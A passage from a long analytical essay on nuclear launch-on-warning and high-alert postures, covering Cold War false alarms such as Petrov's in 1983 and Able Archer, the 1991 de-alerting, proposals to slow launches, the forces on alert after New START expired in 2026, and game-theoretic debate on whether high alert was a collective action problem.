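If a country waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates, the first ones may kill the people who give the launch orders. Soviet precautions against this included backup command posts and Perimeter, a system of missiles that would fly over the country and transmit the launch order directly to the silos.

Podvig describes several conditions for its use. The leaders would first have to send the preliminary command, authorising a reserve command post to act. Before it could order a launch, the post would also need confirmation of nuclear explosions and would have to establish that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

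Western writers often call this system the Dead Hand and describe it as a machine that would retaliate automatically. In the 1980s, Soviet officials did consider switching on an automatic mode during a crisis and telling the United States that they had done so, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. According to Podvig, the documents show that the idea had too little support and that the system never operated in this way, so somebody would still have had to judge the situation before ordering a launch. How much freedom that person would have had is unknown.

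A backup like this can make a false alarm less dangerous, because leaders who expect retaliation even if they are killed have less reason to hurry. It relieves the pressure that American officers described when they worried about warheads on Washington. But a few officers in a bunker, cut off from everyone else, might have to decide whether to fight a nuclear war.

### RYaN

By early 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was calling the timely detection of an attack the agency's main work. The effort became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Many Soviet commanders had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941. They also expected the military balance to shift against them, because the United States was developing more accurate missiles and was due to begin stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany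 in late 1983. Soviet officials claimed the Pershing II could reach Moscow.

KGB officers abroad received lists of things to watch for. Some were military, such as faster maintenance of nuclear weapons. Others were signs that a government expected a war, such as officials suddenly leaving dinners, museums closing to remove their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. Computers in Moscow would eventually combine the reports and estimate the danger.

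Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later said that posts abroad had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. If so, officials in Moscow may have received reports that looked like evidence but reflected their own suspicions. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House, saw this as a "self-reinforcing cycle" that made Soviet leaders steadily more anxious.

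In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles thinks the board greatly exaggerated the importance of RYaN. He used East German and Czechoslovak archives to show that it was still a research project in 1983. The services finalised their list of 292 indicators only in 1986. A month before the supposed crisis, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". East Germany's own foreign intelligence chief considered the project a waste of time.

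Miles shows convincingly that no working RYaN computer could have led the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, to expect an attack. He is less convincing on the reports from abroad. The KGB had sent instructions to some of its posts in February 1983, and those posts could have sent misleading reports to Moscow whether or not the computer there worked. But RYaN's staff would have been the first to read the reports, and nobody has found documents showing that the reports frightened the leaders.

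### The alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, entered service in December 1982. By the following September it had seven working satellites, which sent their data to a command centre at Serpukhov-15, south-west of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge there on the night of 26 September.

A computer reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* puts the total at five. The alarm went automatically to the headquarters of the early-warning forces and apparently to the General Staff. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. They could also see the satellite's image, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov told his superiors that he thought the alarm was false.

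He had several reasons besides the picture to doubt the warning. A sudden attack seemed unlikely to him even at a tense time, and he did not think the Americans would start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. The system was also new and known to make mistakes. The ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. A commission later found that the system's software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

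In a 2022 post for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig argued that Petrov was nowhere near the decision to launch, contrary to the popular account that he personally prevented a nuclear war. Three levels of command stood above him: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Their officers received false alarms fairly regularly. If all of them had believed this one, the most they could have done was persuade the leaders to send the preliminary command. The General Staff would then have waited for explosions, which would not have come.

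Podvig wrote in 2022 that officers at some level would certainly have recognised the alarm as false, but in his 2025 paper he calls this likely. The later wording fits the evidence better, because nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had told them the attack was real, and Petrov did not know either. The system's designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the signals, so Petrov needed courage to contradict the computers.

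Other Soviet mistakes support Podvig's view. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode while showing the site to a senior party official, without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to land, and nobody started the procedure for retaliation. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on alert, and all but one recognised the mistake.

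The officers who dismissed these alarms knew that their equipment was unreliable, and most of them expected a nuclear war to come only after a long crisis. In ordinary times, both beliefs made them more likely to doubt a warning. But in a long crisis the second belief would have made a warning more credible, so we can infer little from Petrov's success about what an officer in his position would have done if NATO and Soviet troops had already been fighting.

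### Able Archer

Every autumn NATO practised the procedures for releasing its nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, which involved headquarters and messages rather than armies in the field. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually used nuclear weapons to stop them.

Able Archer came at a bad time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and in October the United States had invaded Grenada. According to a British intelligence report quoted by the National Security Archive, NATO had also changed the format of its messages for the exercise, and the forces moved on paper through each stage from normal readiness to general alert. In earlier years they had started at general alert.

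On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany went on heightened alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, described this in a January 1989 memo. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and have it ready within 30 minutes, which would have meant at least 108 aircraft in total. He later learned that Soviet air units in Poland had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

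Perroots saw the first report on the morning of 5 November, and his commander, General Billy Minter, asked him whether American forces should raise their own alert level. Perroots said there was not enough evidence to justify it, so they left the level unchanged. The message about the units in Poland is dated 2 December. Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known everything at the time.

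His memo prompted the advisory board to investigate. Its staff interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, and in February 1990 the board reported that American actions might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board had little doubt that the exercise had worried the Soviets, and thought some of their forces had been preparing to strike first or to retaliate. It criticised American intelligence for telling President Reagan in 1984 that Soviet talk of war was propaganda. The National Security Archive spent 12 years getting the report released, and sees it as the best evidence that the scare was real.

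Miles argues that Soviet leaders never expected an attack. They knew the exercise took place every year, and East German officers had seen an outline of the scenario beforehand. A Soviet-bloc spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo held an emergency meeting within a day of the Korean airliner's downing, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic matters. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, then deputy chief of the General Staff, later said that nobody considered war imminent, and Mikhail Gorbachev said the matter never came to his attention. Miles also notes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise reached its nuclear stage, which would be very unlikely if officers had feared that the exercise was hiding a real attack.

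### What divides the two accounts

The board relied on American intercepts, Gordievsky's reports and interviews with Western officials, while Miles used the archives of Moscow's allies and the recollections of former Soviet officials. Neither had the records of the KGB or the Soviet General Staff, which remain mostly closed.

The evidence on both sides has weaknesses. Former officials may not want to admit they panicked, and East German reports show only indirectly what people in Moscow thought. Gordievsky didn't believe in the threat himself and knew nothing about the air alert, and no one has found the urgent telegram he remembered receiving during the exercise. Miles rightly points out that many popular accounts depend on Gordievsky's story, but the evidence for the air alert comes from intercepted Soviet communications.

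The air alert is the hardest fact for Miles to explain. He accepts that some units took precautions, but describes them as ordinary signalling during a large exercise. Perroots's memo became public in February 2021, after Miles's article appeared. The following month, Miles (2021) still called the scare a myth in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*. The State Department has since removed the memo from its official history, and the National Security Archive published copies of the deleted pages in November 2025.

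Sources also differ on the dates of Able Archer. The British report gives 2 to 11 November, Perroots remembered it starting on the 3rd, and Miles gives 7 to 11 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) rejects the British dates on the basis of an Air Force report written after the exercise. On Miles's dates, the Soviet alert began five days before Able Archer did. This makes the cause of the alert less certain, though the two could still have been related, because NATO sent some messages beforehand and other exercises had taken place that autumn.

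The most likely explanation is that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack, but some of their air commanders took nuclear precautions anyway. A commander might arm a few squadrons even if he thought an attack unlikely, because doing so takes little effort and unprepared aircraft would be destroyed on the ground if an attack came. In February 1984 a journal of the Soviet General Staff complained that NATO's exercises had become difficult to tell apart from preparations for a real attack. The journal was confidential and the complaint was reasonable, so it is less likely to have been propaganda.

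### When each side watches the other

The political scientist Paul Bracken described the general danger in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), which was published too early to owe much to Able Archer. Blair developed a similar argument in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993). Each country monitors the other's forces and takes precautions when it sees something worrying. The other country's sensors pick up those precautions as a warning, so the two systems start to behave like a single one that nobody designed and no government controls.

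Two alert systems that are safe separately can be dangerous when they react to each other. Suppose each country raises its alert whenever it sees the other do so, and lowers it once the reason has gone. If only one country had this rule, a false alarm would cause a short alert that ended when officers found the mistake. If both have it, the first country's alert causes a second one, and the first country then has a reason to stay on alert even if its officers have found the original fault, because the other country's aircraft are now armed.

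The link can also make the evidence misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American officers have an alarm with a 1 percent chance of being real, and they check whether Soviet forces are on unusual alert. They expect to see such an alert before 90 percent of real attacks, but on only 1 percent of ordinary days. If they see one, Bayes' rule raises the probability of an attack to 48 percent. But if American precautions after a false alarm cause a Soviet alert half of the time, the correct probability is less than 2 percent. Officers who forget that the Soviets are watching them could mistake a reaction to their own alert for independent confirmation of an attack.

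The events of November 1983 follow the first half of such a cycle.

| Step | What happened in November 1983 |
|---|---|
| One side does something that could be a preparation for war | NATO rehearses the release of nuclear weapons |
| The other side detects it and takes a precaution | Soviet air units arm aircraft, probably in response |
| The first side detects the precaution | American intelligence reports part of the alert within about two days |
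| The first side raises its own alert | Minter considers it, but Perroots advises against it |
| The other side responds again, and the alerts keep rising | Did not happen |
| One side mistakes an alert for an attack and launches | Did not happen |

If Minter had raised the alert, Soviet officers would have seen American crews arming real aircraft at bases that were already simulating that step. According to Gordievsky, KGB analysts expected a real attack to begin from the alert stage the exercise had reached. Perroots wondered what might have happened, and the CIA analysts who answered his memo accepted that an American alert could have had "serious escalatory consequences".

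No public record shows a cycle that continued much further than this one. In 1962 the Soviet Union raised its alert level after the United States did, but not as far, and in 1973 it did not respond to the American alert at all. In Schelling's terms, both sides seem to have reacted weakly enough for the alerts to settle down. But these are only a few cases, and American and Soviet troops were not fighting each other in any of them.

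Slow intelligence may have helped in 1983. The Americans learned about the most alarming part of the Soviet alert a month late, so it could not influence Minter's decision. They might have reacted more strongly if they had known sooner. The Soviet bloc's spy in Brussels, however, probably calmed his own side, because he could report that NATO did not intend to attack. A government that learns more about its opponent's forces, but no more about its opponent's intentions, can become more nervous.

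The final step in the table depends on how the Soviet Union planned to fight. Blair believed it too had come to rely on launching quickly. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions, rising alerts alone would probably not have led to a Soviet launch. The greater danger would then have been an American launch on a false warning, or a Soviet decision to strike first in Europe because NATO seemed about to attack.

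## 1991 to 2026: forces taken off alert and forces kept on it

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would take all its bombers off alert. The Strategic Air Command took the bombers off alert the next day, 34 years after it had first put them on the runways, and crews moved their weapons into storage. Bush also took off alert 450 Minuteman II missiles that the United States was already due to scrap under START, a treaty he and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed in July. He ordered the Army to destroy its tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range battlefield arms, and the Navy to remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines.

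Gorbachev replied on 5 October. He took 503 land-based missiles off alert, including 134 with multiple warheads, and said six missile submarines were leaving service. He confined his rail-mounted missiles to their bases and matched most of Bush's measures on tactical weapons. He also promised to keep bomber weapons in storage, which required no change because Soviet bombers had never stood alert with nuclear weapons on board.

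The exchange of 1991 took eight days, whereas START had taken nine years to negotiate and did not come into force until December 1994. The 1991 exchange was quick partly because the failed coup in Moscow that August made Washington worry that a collapsing Soviet state might lose control of its smaller weapons. Podvig finds it remarkable that thousands of these warheads returned to Russia during the upheaval, apparently without incident and mostly before any Western help arrived.

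### Arms control without a treaty

*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first published in 1960, had described how something like this could work. One side makes a change and keeps it for as long as the other does something comparable. Schelling's example was the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. The two governments maintained it without signing anything, presumably because each expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. He thought this needed no trust, only a shared interest in avoiding a war by mistake.

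Schelling also thought such restraint had to be simple. If each side chose its own mix of permitted and forbidden tests, neither could easily tell whether the other was keeping to the bargain, whereas "no tests" is hard to misread. Bush's steps were simple in this way, because he stood down all the bombers and gave up all the Army's nuclear weapons, which left no percentages to argue about.

The exchange was also easier because both leaders mostly gave up weapons they could spare. Most of the missiles they took off alert were old and awaiting retirement, and neither government would have been in danger if the other had cheated. The exchange therefore shows that two rivals can relax their alert quickly once each has a secure second-strike force, which fits an assurance game. It is weaker evidence about the newer missiles that both kept on alert. The United States also stood down its bombers,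 which were the easiest weapons to recall after a mistaken launch, but kept most of its missiles ready.

The main drawback of going without a treaty was that nobody could check the results properly. Satellites can show whether bombers are parked beside a runway, but a silo looks the same from above whether or not its missile can fire. The 1991 pledges on tactical warheads included no inspections or exchange of numbers, and American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all of them. The uncertainty is still large. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) notes that American intelligence has for several years put the number of Russian non-strategic warheads between 1,000 and 2,000.

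### Detargeting

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. American crews aimed their Minuteman missiles at the open ocean instead.

The detargeting pledge made very little difference. The wartime targets stayed in the computers, and crews could restore them in seconds. Neither side could check what the other had done. At most, detargeting would make a missile launched without an order land in the sea, and Blair maintained that a Russian missile would switch back to its wartime target by itself. Detargeting gives no protection against a launch on a false warning, because the crews would be following a valid order that specifies which targets to use.

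### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres, within view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula. In the usual account, given for example in Kimball's *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), the rocket looked on Russian radar like the start of an American nuclear attack, and Yeltsin reported that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. A single missile could look like the start of an attack because an attacker might first explode one warhead high above Russia to blind its radars.

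Podvig accepts that the radar detected the rocket and that the warning system seems to have raised an alarm, but he doubts the account of Yeltsin's role. The day after the launch, Yeltsin said that he had used his Cheget, the briefcase terminal that links the president to the military leadership. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on the 25th, and some evidence suggests that on the 26th officers showed Yeltsin how his worked. In the first news report, the Interfax agency claimed that Russian missile defences had shot the rocket down. Russia had no missile defences in the area, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

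Even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase, under the standard procedure he and his commanders could at most have sent the preliminary command, which does not launch any missiles, and no account claims that they sent it. The popular story that Yeltsin had minutes to decide whether to destroy the United States therefore looks wrong on two counts, although the evidence about whether he opened the briefcase is thin because it depends on what a few people were willing to tell researchers.

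The radar operators probably never received Norway's advance notice of the launch, and the rocket was much larger than any flown from Andøya before. Norway then changed its notification procedures.

### The joint warning centre

In September 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share warning data. American and Russian officers sat together in Colorado Springs over New Year 2000, in case the change of date confused either side's computers. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow, where officers of both countries would watch reports of missile launches.

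It never opened. The two governments argued over taxes and over who would pay if something went wrong during construction, and worsening relations ended the project.

The centre would have been useful in a case like the Norwegian one, because American satellites could have shown the Russians that the rocket had left a research site in Norway rather than a submarine. The centre would have helped much less if Russian officers suspected the United States itself, because a country planning a surprise attack would not report its own missiles. Schelling's argument for paying for a nervous partner's padlock applies better here, since Russia would gain more from good satellites of its own than from American data it could not trust when it most feared an American attack.

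### Slowing the missiles down

Blair and others wanted to de-alert the missiles that Bush and Gorbachev had left on alert. Their proposals differ in how much they would delay a launch and in whether the other side could see the changes.

The quickest way to take a Minuteman off alert is to use the safety switch already in its silo. Maintenance crews open this switch before they work on the missile so that its motor cannot ignite. If crews pin the switch open, nobody in the launch control centre can fire the missile until another crew drives to the silo and removes the pin. The Air Force used this method on the Minuteman IIs in 1991.

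Removing the warheads and storing them elsewhere takes longer to reverse. To put them back, crews would need special vehicles, an armed convoy and many hours of work at each silo. This is harder to do with submarines, which need their warheads on board when they leave port. Submarines could stay out of range of their targets, but the American Trident missile flies more than 7,000 kilometres, so large parts of the ocean are within range of at least one target.

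A government could also remove the launch-on-warning options from its war plans without changing the hardware. The missiles could still launch within minutes of an order, but officers would not brief the president on options for launching them before the first incoming warhead landed.

| Step | What it takes to reverse it | Time added for one missile | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
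| Drop launch-on-warning options from the plans | Staff write new options and retrain crews | None | No |
| Pin the safety switch open | A crew visits the silo | Hours | Only by entering the silo |
| Store warheads separately | Crews bring back and refit each warhead | About a day | Yes, by inspecting silos |
| Keep submarines out of range | The submarine sails closer | Hours to days, depending on distance | Not without giving away its position |

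The times are rough, and restoring a whole force takes much longer than restoring one missile. In an invented example, 40 crews that each removed three pins a day would restore 400 missiles in a little over three days. If each of the three missile bases could refit warheads on two missiles a day, restoring the same force would take about 67 days. Removing the warheads gives more protection against a hasty decision, but it also lengthens the period in which one side may be ready and the other not.

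### Would a race to re-alert be worse?

De-alerted missiles can be put back on alert. Suppose both countries have pinned their switches and a serious crisis begins. Each government knows that the other could send out crews to remove the pins at any time. If the Americans needed two days to re-alert their missiles and the Russians needed four, American missiles could, for two days, strike silos whose missiles could not yet launch. The Russians would therefore want to start early, and the Americans would see them starting. Opponents of de-alerting argue that this would turn the crisis into a race, and that missiles already on alert at least give neither side a reason to hurry.

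Wright replied in 2015 that de-alerting should go together with removing the launch-on-warning options. The missiles are on alert so that a president can carry out those options. Without those options, nobody needs to re-alert the missiles in a crisis, so there is no race to do it first.

Wright's argument depends on whether the rest of the force could deter an attack. When he wrote, the United States had 450 silo missiles and about 1,500 warheads on long-range missiles of all kinds. He calculated that if Russia destroyed every silo, about 1,050 warheads would remain on submarines, with a combined explosive power around 14,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. He found it absurd that Russia would fear 1,500 warheads but not 1,050. He counted every submarine, although some are always in port, where an attack would destroy them. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States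 Nuclear Weapons 2026* that American submarines carry about 970 warheads. If a third of these were in port, around 650 would survive, which hardly changes Wright's conclusion.

Even without launch-on-warning options, governments would have reasons to re-alert their forces. The United States raised its alert level in 1969 and 1973 mainly as a signal, and a government might do so again. American war plans have also traditionally called for striking enemy missiles before they can be used, which planners call damage limitation. A country with such plans gains from having its own missiles ready first, and its rival knows this. Removing launch-on-warning options would therefore end the race to re-alert only if each side also had little to gain from striking the other's silos.

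The existing system already involves some re-alerting. Since 1991, crews have had to load weapons onto American bombers before a nuclear mission, and the Air Force practises this every April at Minot in North Dakota. Few people argue that the United States should put the bombers back on permanent alert to avoid a race to load them.

The two sides disagree about whether de-alerting would prevent more risk than a race to re-alert would add in a crisis. For a rough calculation, suppose that keeping missiles on alert creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a launch on a false warning, that de-alerting removes this risk, and that a serious crisis occurs once every 20 years. Over each 20-year period, de-alerting then reduces the risk of war by 20 × 1/10,000, or 0.2 percentage points. It makes war less likely overall unless the race to re-alert adds more than that to the risk of war in each crisis.

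This makes de-alerting look better than it is, because officers are most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, when the missiles would probably be back on alert. Removing the launch-on-warning options could still help during a crisis, so it seems to be the more important half of Wright's proposal. It is also the half that no inspector can verify.

### Why the American missiles stayed on alert

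George W. Bush criticised the posture during his 2000 campaign, and Barack Obama later promised during his own campaign to take missiles off hair-trigger alert. As president, neither took the Minutemen off alert. Each administration since 1994 has reviewed its nuclear policy, and Kristensen and colleagues find that the reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022 were fairly consistent with one another.

Obama's officials considered lower alert rates in 2010 but rejected them because an enemy might have a reason to attack before the United States had finished putting its forces back on alert. They also wanted to keep the president's options open. Wright answered that wanting to keep options open does not justify keeping one whose risks outweigh its benefits, and that much of arms control means giving up dangerous options. In 2013 Obama told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launching under attack in its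 planning but to retain the ability. The first Trump administration defended the alert posture in 2018 and repeated the objection about a rush to re-alert.

The deterrence argument is stronger than the argument about options. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* makes much the same case as Harold Brown did in 1970, that an enemy has no incentive to attack silos that may be empty. An attack would also use up about half the warheads on Russia's deployed missiles, since aiming two at each of 400 silos would take 800 of roughly 1,600. But Russia would need just as many warheads if the missiles in those silos could not launch for a day. Keeping them on alert adds only uncertainty about a quick launch to a deterrent that already includes several hundred warheads at sea.

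The reviews seem to have treated the current posture as the safe choice and put the burden of proof on the alternative. This is understandable, since officials would be blamed if a change went wrong but not for a false alarm that had not yet happened.

### Who is on alert now

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, updated with figures for 2026) estimates that about 2,100 American, Russian, British and French warheads are on high alert. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI gives 2,100 to 2,200, as reported in Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026). Kristensen and Korda also produce SIPRI's estimates, so the two figures are not independent. Nearly all of the warheads belong to the United States and Russia. An earlier United Nations study, summarised by Kristensen in *New Report*, found that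 Britain and France keep theirs at a lower level of readiness.

| Deployed warheads, early 2026 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 892 |
| Submarine missiles | about 970 | 704 |
| At bomber bases | 300 | 200 |
| Tactical bombs at European bases | about 100 | none |

Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia can launch its silo and submarine missiles within minutes. Russia keeps its tactical warheads in central storage. In December 2024 Putin said it was important to keep non-strategic forces on constant alert. That would be a major change if he meant the warheads, but analysts have seen no sign that Russia has attached them to their missiles. Only Putin, his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff are believed to have the briefcases for authorising a launch, and one of the other two has to sign Putin's order.

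Russia may have moved closer to launching on warning. In 2020 its published doctrine listed "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. In 2024 Russia added reliable data on a massive attack by aircraft, cruise missiles or drones crossing the border. Podvig notes that neither condition requires the incoming weapons to be nuclear. He thinks the wording clearly allows for a launch based on warning data alone, but may be meant to keep an attacker guessing. He expects the basic procedure is the same, because the reasons that led Soviet planners to wait for explosions still apply. If Russia has changed it, he writes, false alarms have become more dangerous.

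### China

For decades China kept its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate after an attack, however long that took. Most of its arsenal is still in storage. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads, 34 of them deployed.

The Pentagon believes that China is building the ability to launch on warning, or "early warning counterstrike". Its annual reports point to three new fields with about 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles, which can launch much faster than China's old liquid-fuelled ones. China also has new infrared satellites and large radars, and its forces have practised launching soon after a warning. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the new silos. A Chinese military strategy textbook had already argued in 2013 that launching on a confirmed warning would not break China's promise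 not to use nuclear weapons first.

This is good evidence that China can launch quickly, but weaker evidence that it plans to. A loaded silo may hold a missile without a warhead, which could explain why the Pentagon's figure is so much higher than the count of deployed warheads. But vulnerable silos are an odd choice for a country that intends to ride out an attack. They make more sense if China means to launch quickly, or if it hopes that an attacker will use up warheads on them. China had a small force to protect from American missiles that have become very accurate, so its move resembles the one that the United States made in the 1970s because it feared accurate Soviet missiles.

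### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but did not regulate how quickly either side could launch them. It also let inspectors visit bases up to 18 times a year. Before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the two countries had completed 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. A future agreement to store warheads separately from missiles would need similar inspections.

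Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year. The United States refused, and an American official called the treaty a "bad deal". The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russia nevertheless said it would observe the limits as long as the United States did. This is the kind of reciprocal restraint Schelling described, but without inspections, and only Russia offered it openly. Two days after the treaty ended, Lewis and Stein's podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* found no treaty, tacit understanding or talks, so any deal had apparently lapsed. The 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental war is still in force.

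Either country could now add warheads to its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia could arm its bombers within days, but would need months to fill its submarines and several years to modify all its land-based missiles. They estimate that the increase could in theory reach 60 percent, but the 810 strategic warheads they believe Russia has in storage would allow only about 45 percent. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the US Air Force is ready to put more than one warhead on each Minuteman if ordered. Each silo would then be a more valuable target, because one incoming warhead could destroy two or three American ones, and this would strengthen the case for launching the missiles early.

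### More American options

The Pentagon is reviewing its nuclear strategy. On 5 August its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said the review would look for limited options a president might plausibly use (Arms Control Association, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026). This probably means more types of tactical weapon. In September he told senators that the Pentagon was increasing the president's options for deterring or answering a nuclear attack (testimony published with Klippenstein, *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, 2026).

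These options affect which weapons a president could use and don't change how many missiles are on alert. They could raise or lower the pressure to launch quickly. NDTV's *New Nuclear Plan As US Updates War Strategy Against China Or Russia* cites experts who fear that smaller weapons would make nuclear use seem more practical in a conventional war, when a false alarm would be most believable. But NBC News reported that the review would also place less emphasis on damage limitation. If the United States stopped planning to destroy Russian and Chinese missiles before they could launch, both countries would have less reason to fire on warning. Many members of Congress want a larger long-range force instead, and Colby did not say whether the United States would build one.

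On 19 October Donald Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The next day Putin's spokesman called the absence of a treaty extremely dangerous and urged early talks, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. In mid-November, Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) predicted that the three leaders would discuss the subject at a summit in Shenzhen. The United States wants any new treaty to include China, while Russia wants it to take British and French weapons into account. China says its arsenal is still much too small for it to join.

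## Was high alert really a collective action problem?

The familiar claim about high alert is that it made nuclear war more likely, that nobody wanted that war, and that each side had good reason to stay on alert while the other did. Theorists have argued mostly about the last point, because if it is false, high alert was not a collective action problem.

### When the security dilemma bites

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard account of when two peaceful governments will fail to cooperate. He started from the stag hunt, in which both sides like mutual restraint best. He thought the main obstacle was the harm a government would suffer if it alone held back. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today will chase the rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts his companions. A government that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its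 rival does, so the two no longer have to choose at the same moment.

The problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and a rival can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis counted unprotected missiles and many bombers among the weapons that give attack the advantage, because their owner has to use them before an enemy destroys them. The American bombers of the 1950s met both conditions, since they were vulnerable on the ground and, once they were in the air, it was hard to tell whether their purpose was defensive or offensive.

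Jervis did not think that the nuclear rivalry of his own day met those conditions. Neither superpower could defend itself against nuclear weapons, but each could protect itself by threatening to retaliate. Both could have second-strike forces at once, neither had to react quickly when the other built more weapons, and neither had a reason to strike first in a crisis. He put the cost to the United States of deterring a direct attack at less than 1 percent of its national product. His view counts against using the security dilemma to explain high alert after the 1960s. Jervis did assume that silos protected missiles well, which Pentagon officials were beginning to doubt, but his conclusion holds even without that assumption if the submarines were safe.

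He also warned that governments act on the danger they perceive, which may be greater than the actual danger. One of his examples is a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, and a planner who leaves out mutual restraint will always find arming sensible.

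### Backing down

The usual worry about crisis stability is that a leader who expects war will strike first, because being struck first would be even worse. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games that are completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. In these games, a first strike cannot prevent terrible retaliation. He found four general conditions that ensure stability, and concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on the advantage of striking first.

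The usual worry leaves out the option of backing down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being struck first is worth −100 to a government, striking first −80, and backing down −10. If the government can only attack or wait, it should attack once it thinks war is more than 80 percent likely. If it can also back down, and the enemy would then stop, backing down is better than attacking, no matter how likely war had seemed. If the enemy might attack anyway, backing down is still better unless the chance of that is above about 78 percent.

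This is a good reason to doubt that a crisis would easily push a rational government into starting a nuclear war. But it is little reassurance about false alarms, because a president who believes that missiles are already on their way gains nothing by conceding the dispute.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, went further and denied that the security dilemma and the fear of pre-emption can coherently explain war on their own. War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, have even odds of winning a war over it, and would each lose 20 by fighting. Each expects 30 from a war (half of 100, minus 20), so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30. If striking first raised the attacker's odds to 65 percent, each could expect 45 from attacking, and only divisions between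 45 and 55 would satisfy both. Above 70 percent, no division would. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* states that pre-emptive war requires a first-strike advantage larger than the costs of war, and that this is rare. Such an advantage is hard to imagine between countries that can both retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The historical record also supports this. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for wars in which one side attacked because it thought the other was about to. According to the Carnegie Council, he found three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in 1967. Even these are disputable. Lieber (2007) argues that German leaders in 1914 were not driven to attack by fear that their enemies would move first, whereas Van Evera thought an exaggerated belief in the advantages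 of attacking was a principal cause of that war.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure, 29 percent of 79 major wars since Napoleon. However, its count includes preventive wars, which have little to do with high alert. A government starts a preventive war because it fears that a rival will be stronger in a few years.

Reiter's finding makes a deliberate pre-emptive attack look unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the risk of a launch on a false warning, because no government before the missile age could have made that mistake within half an hour. Pre-emptive wars may also be rare partly because governments that feared a pre-emptive attack protected their forces.

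### How a small doubt can spread

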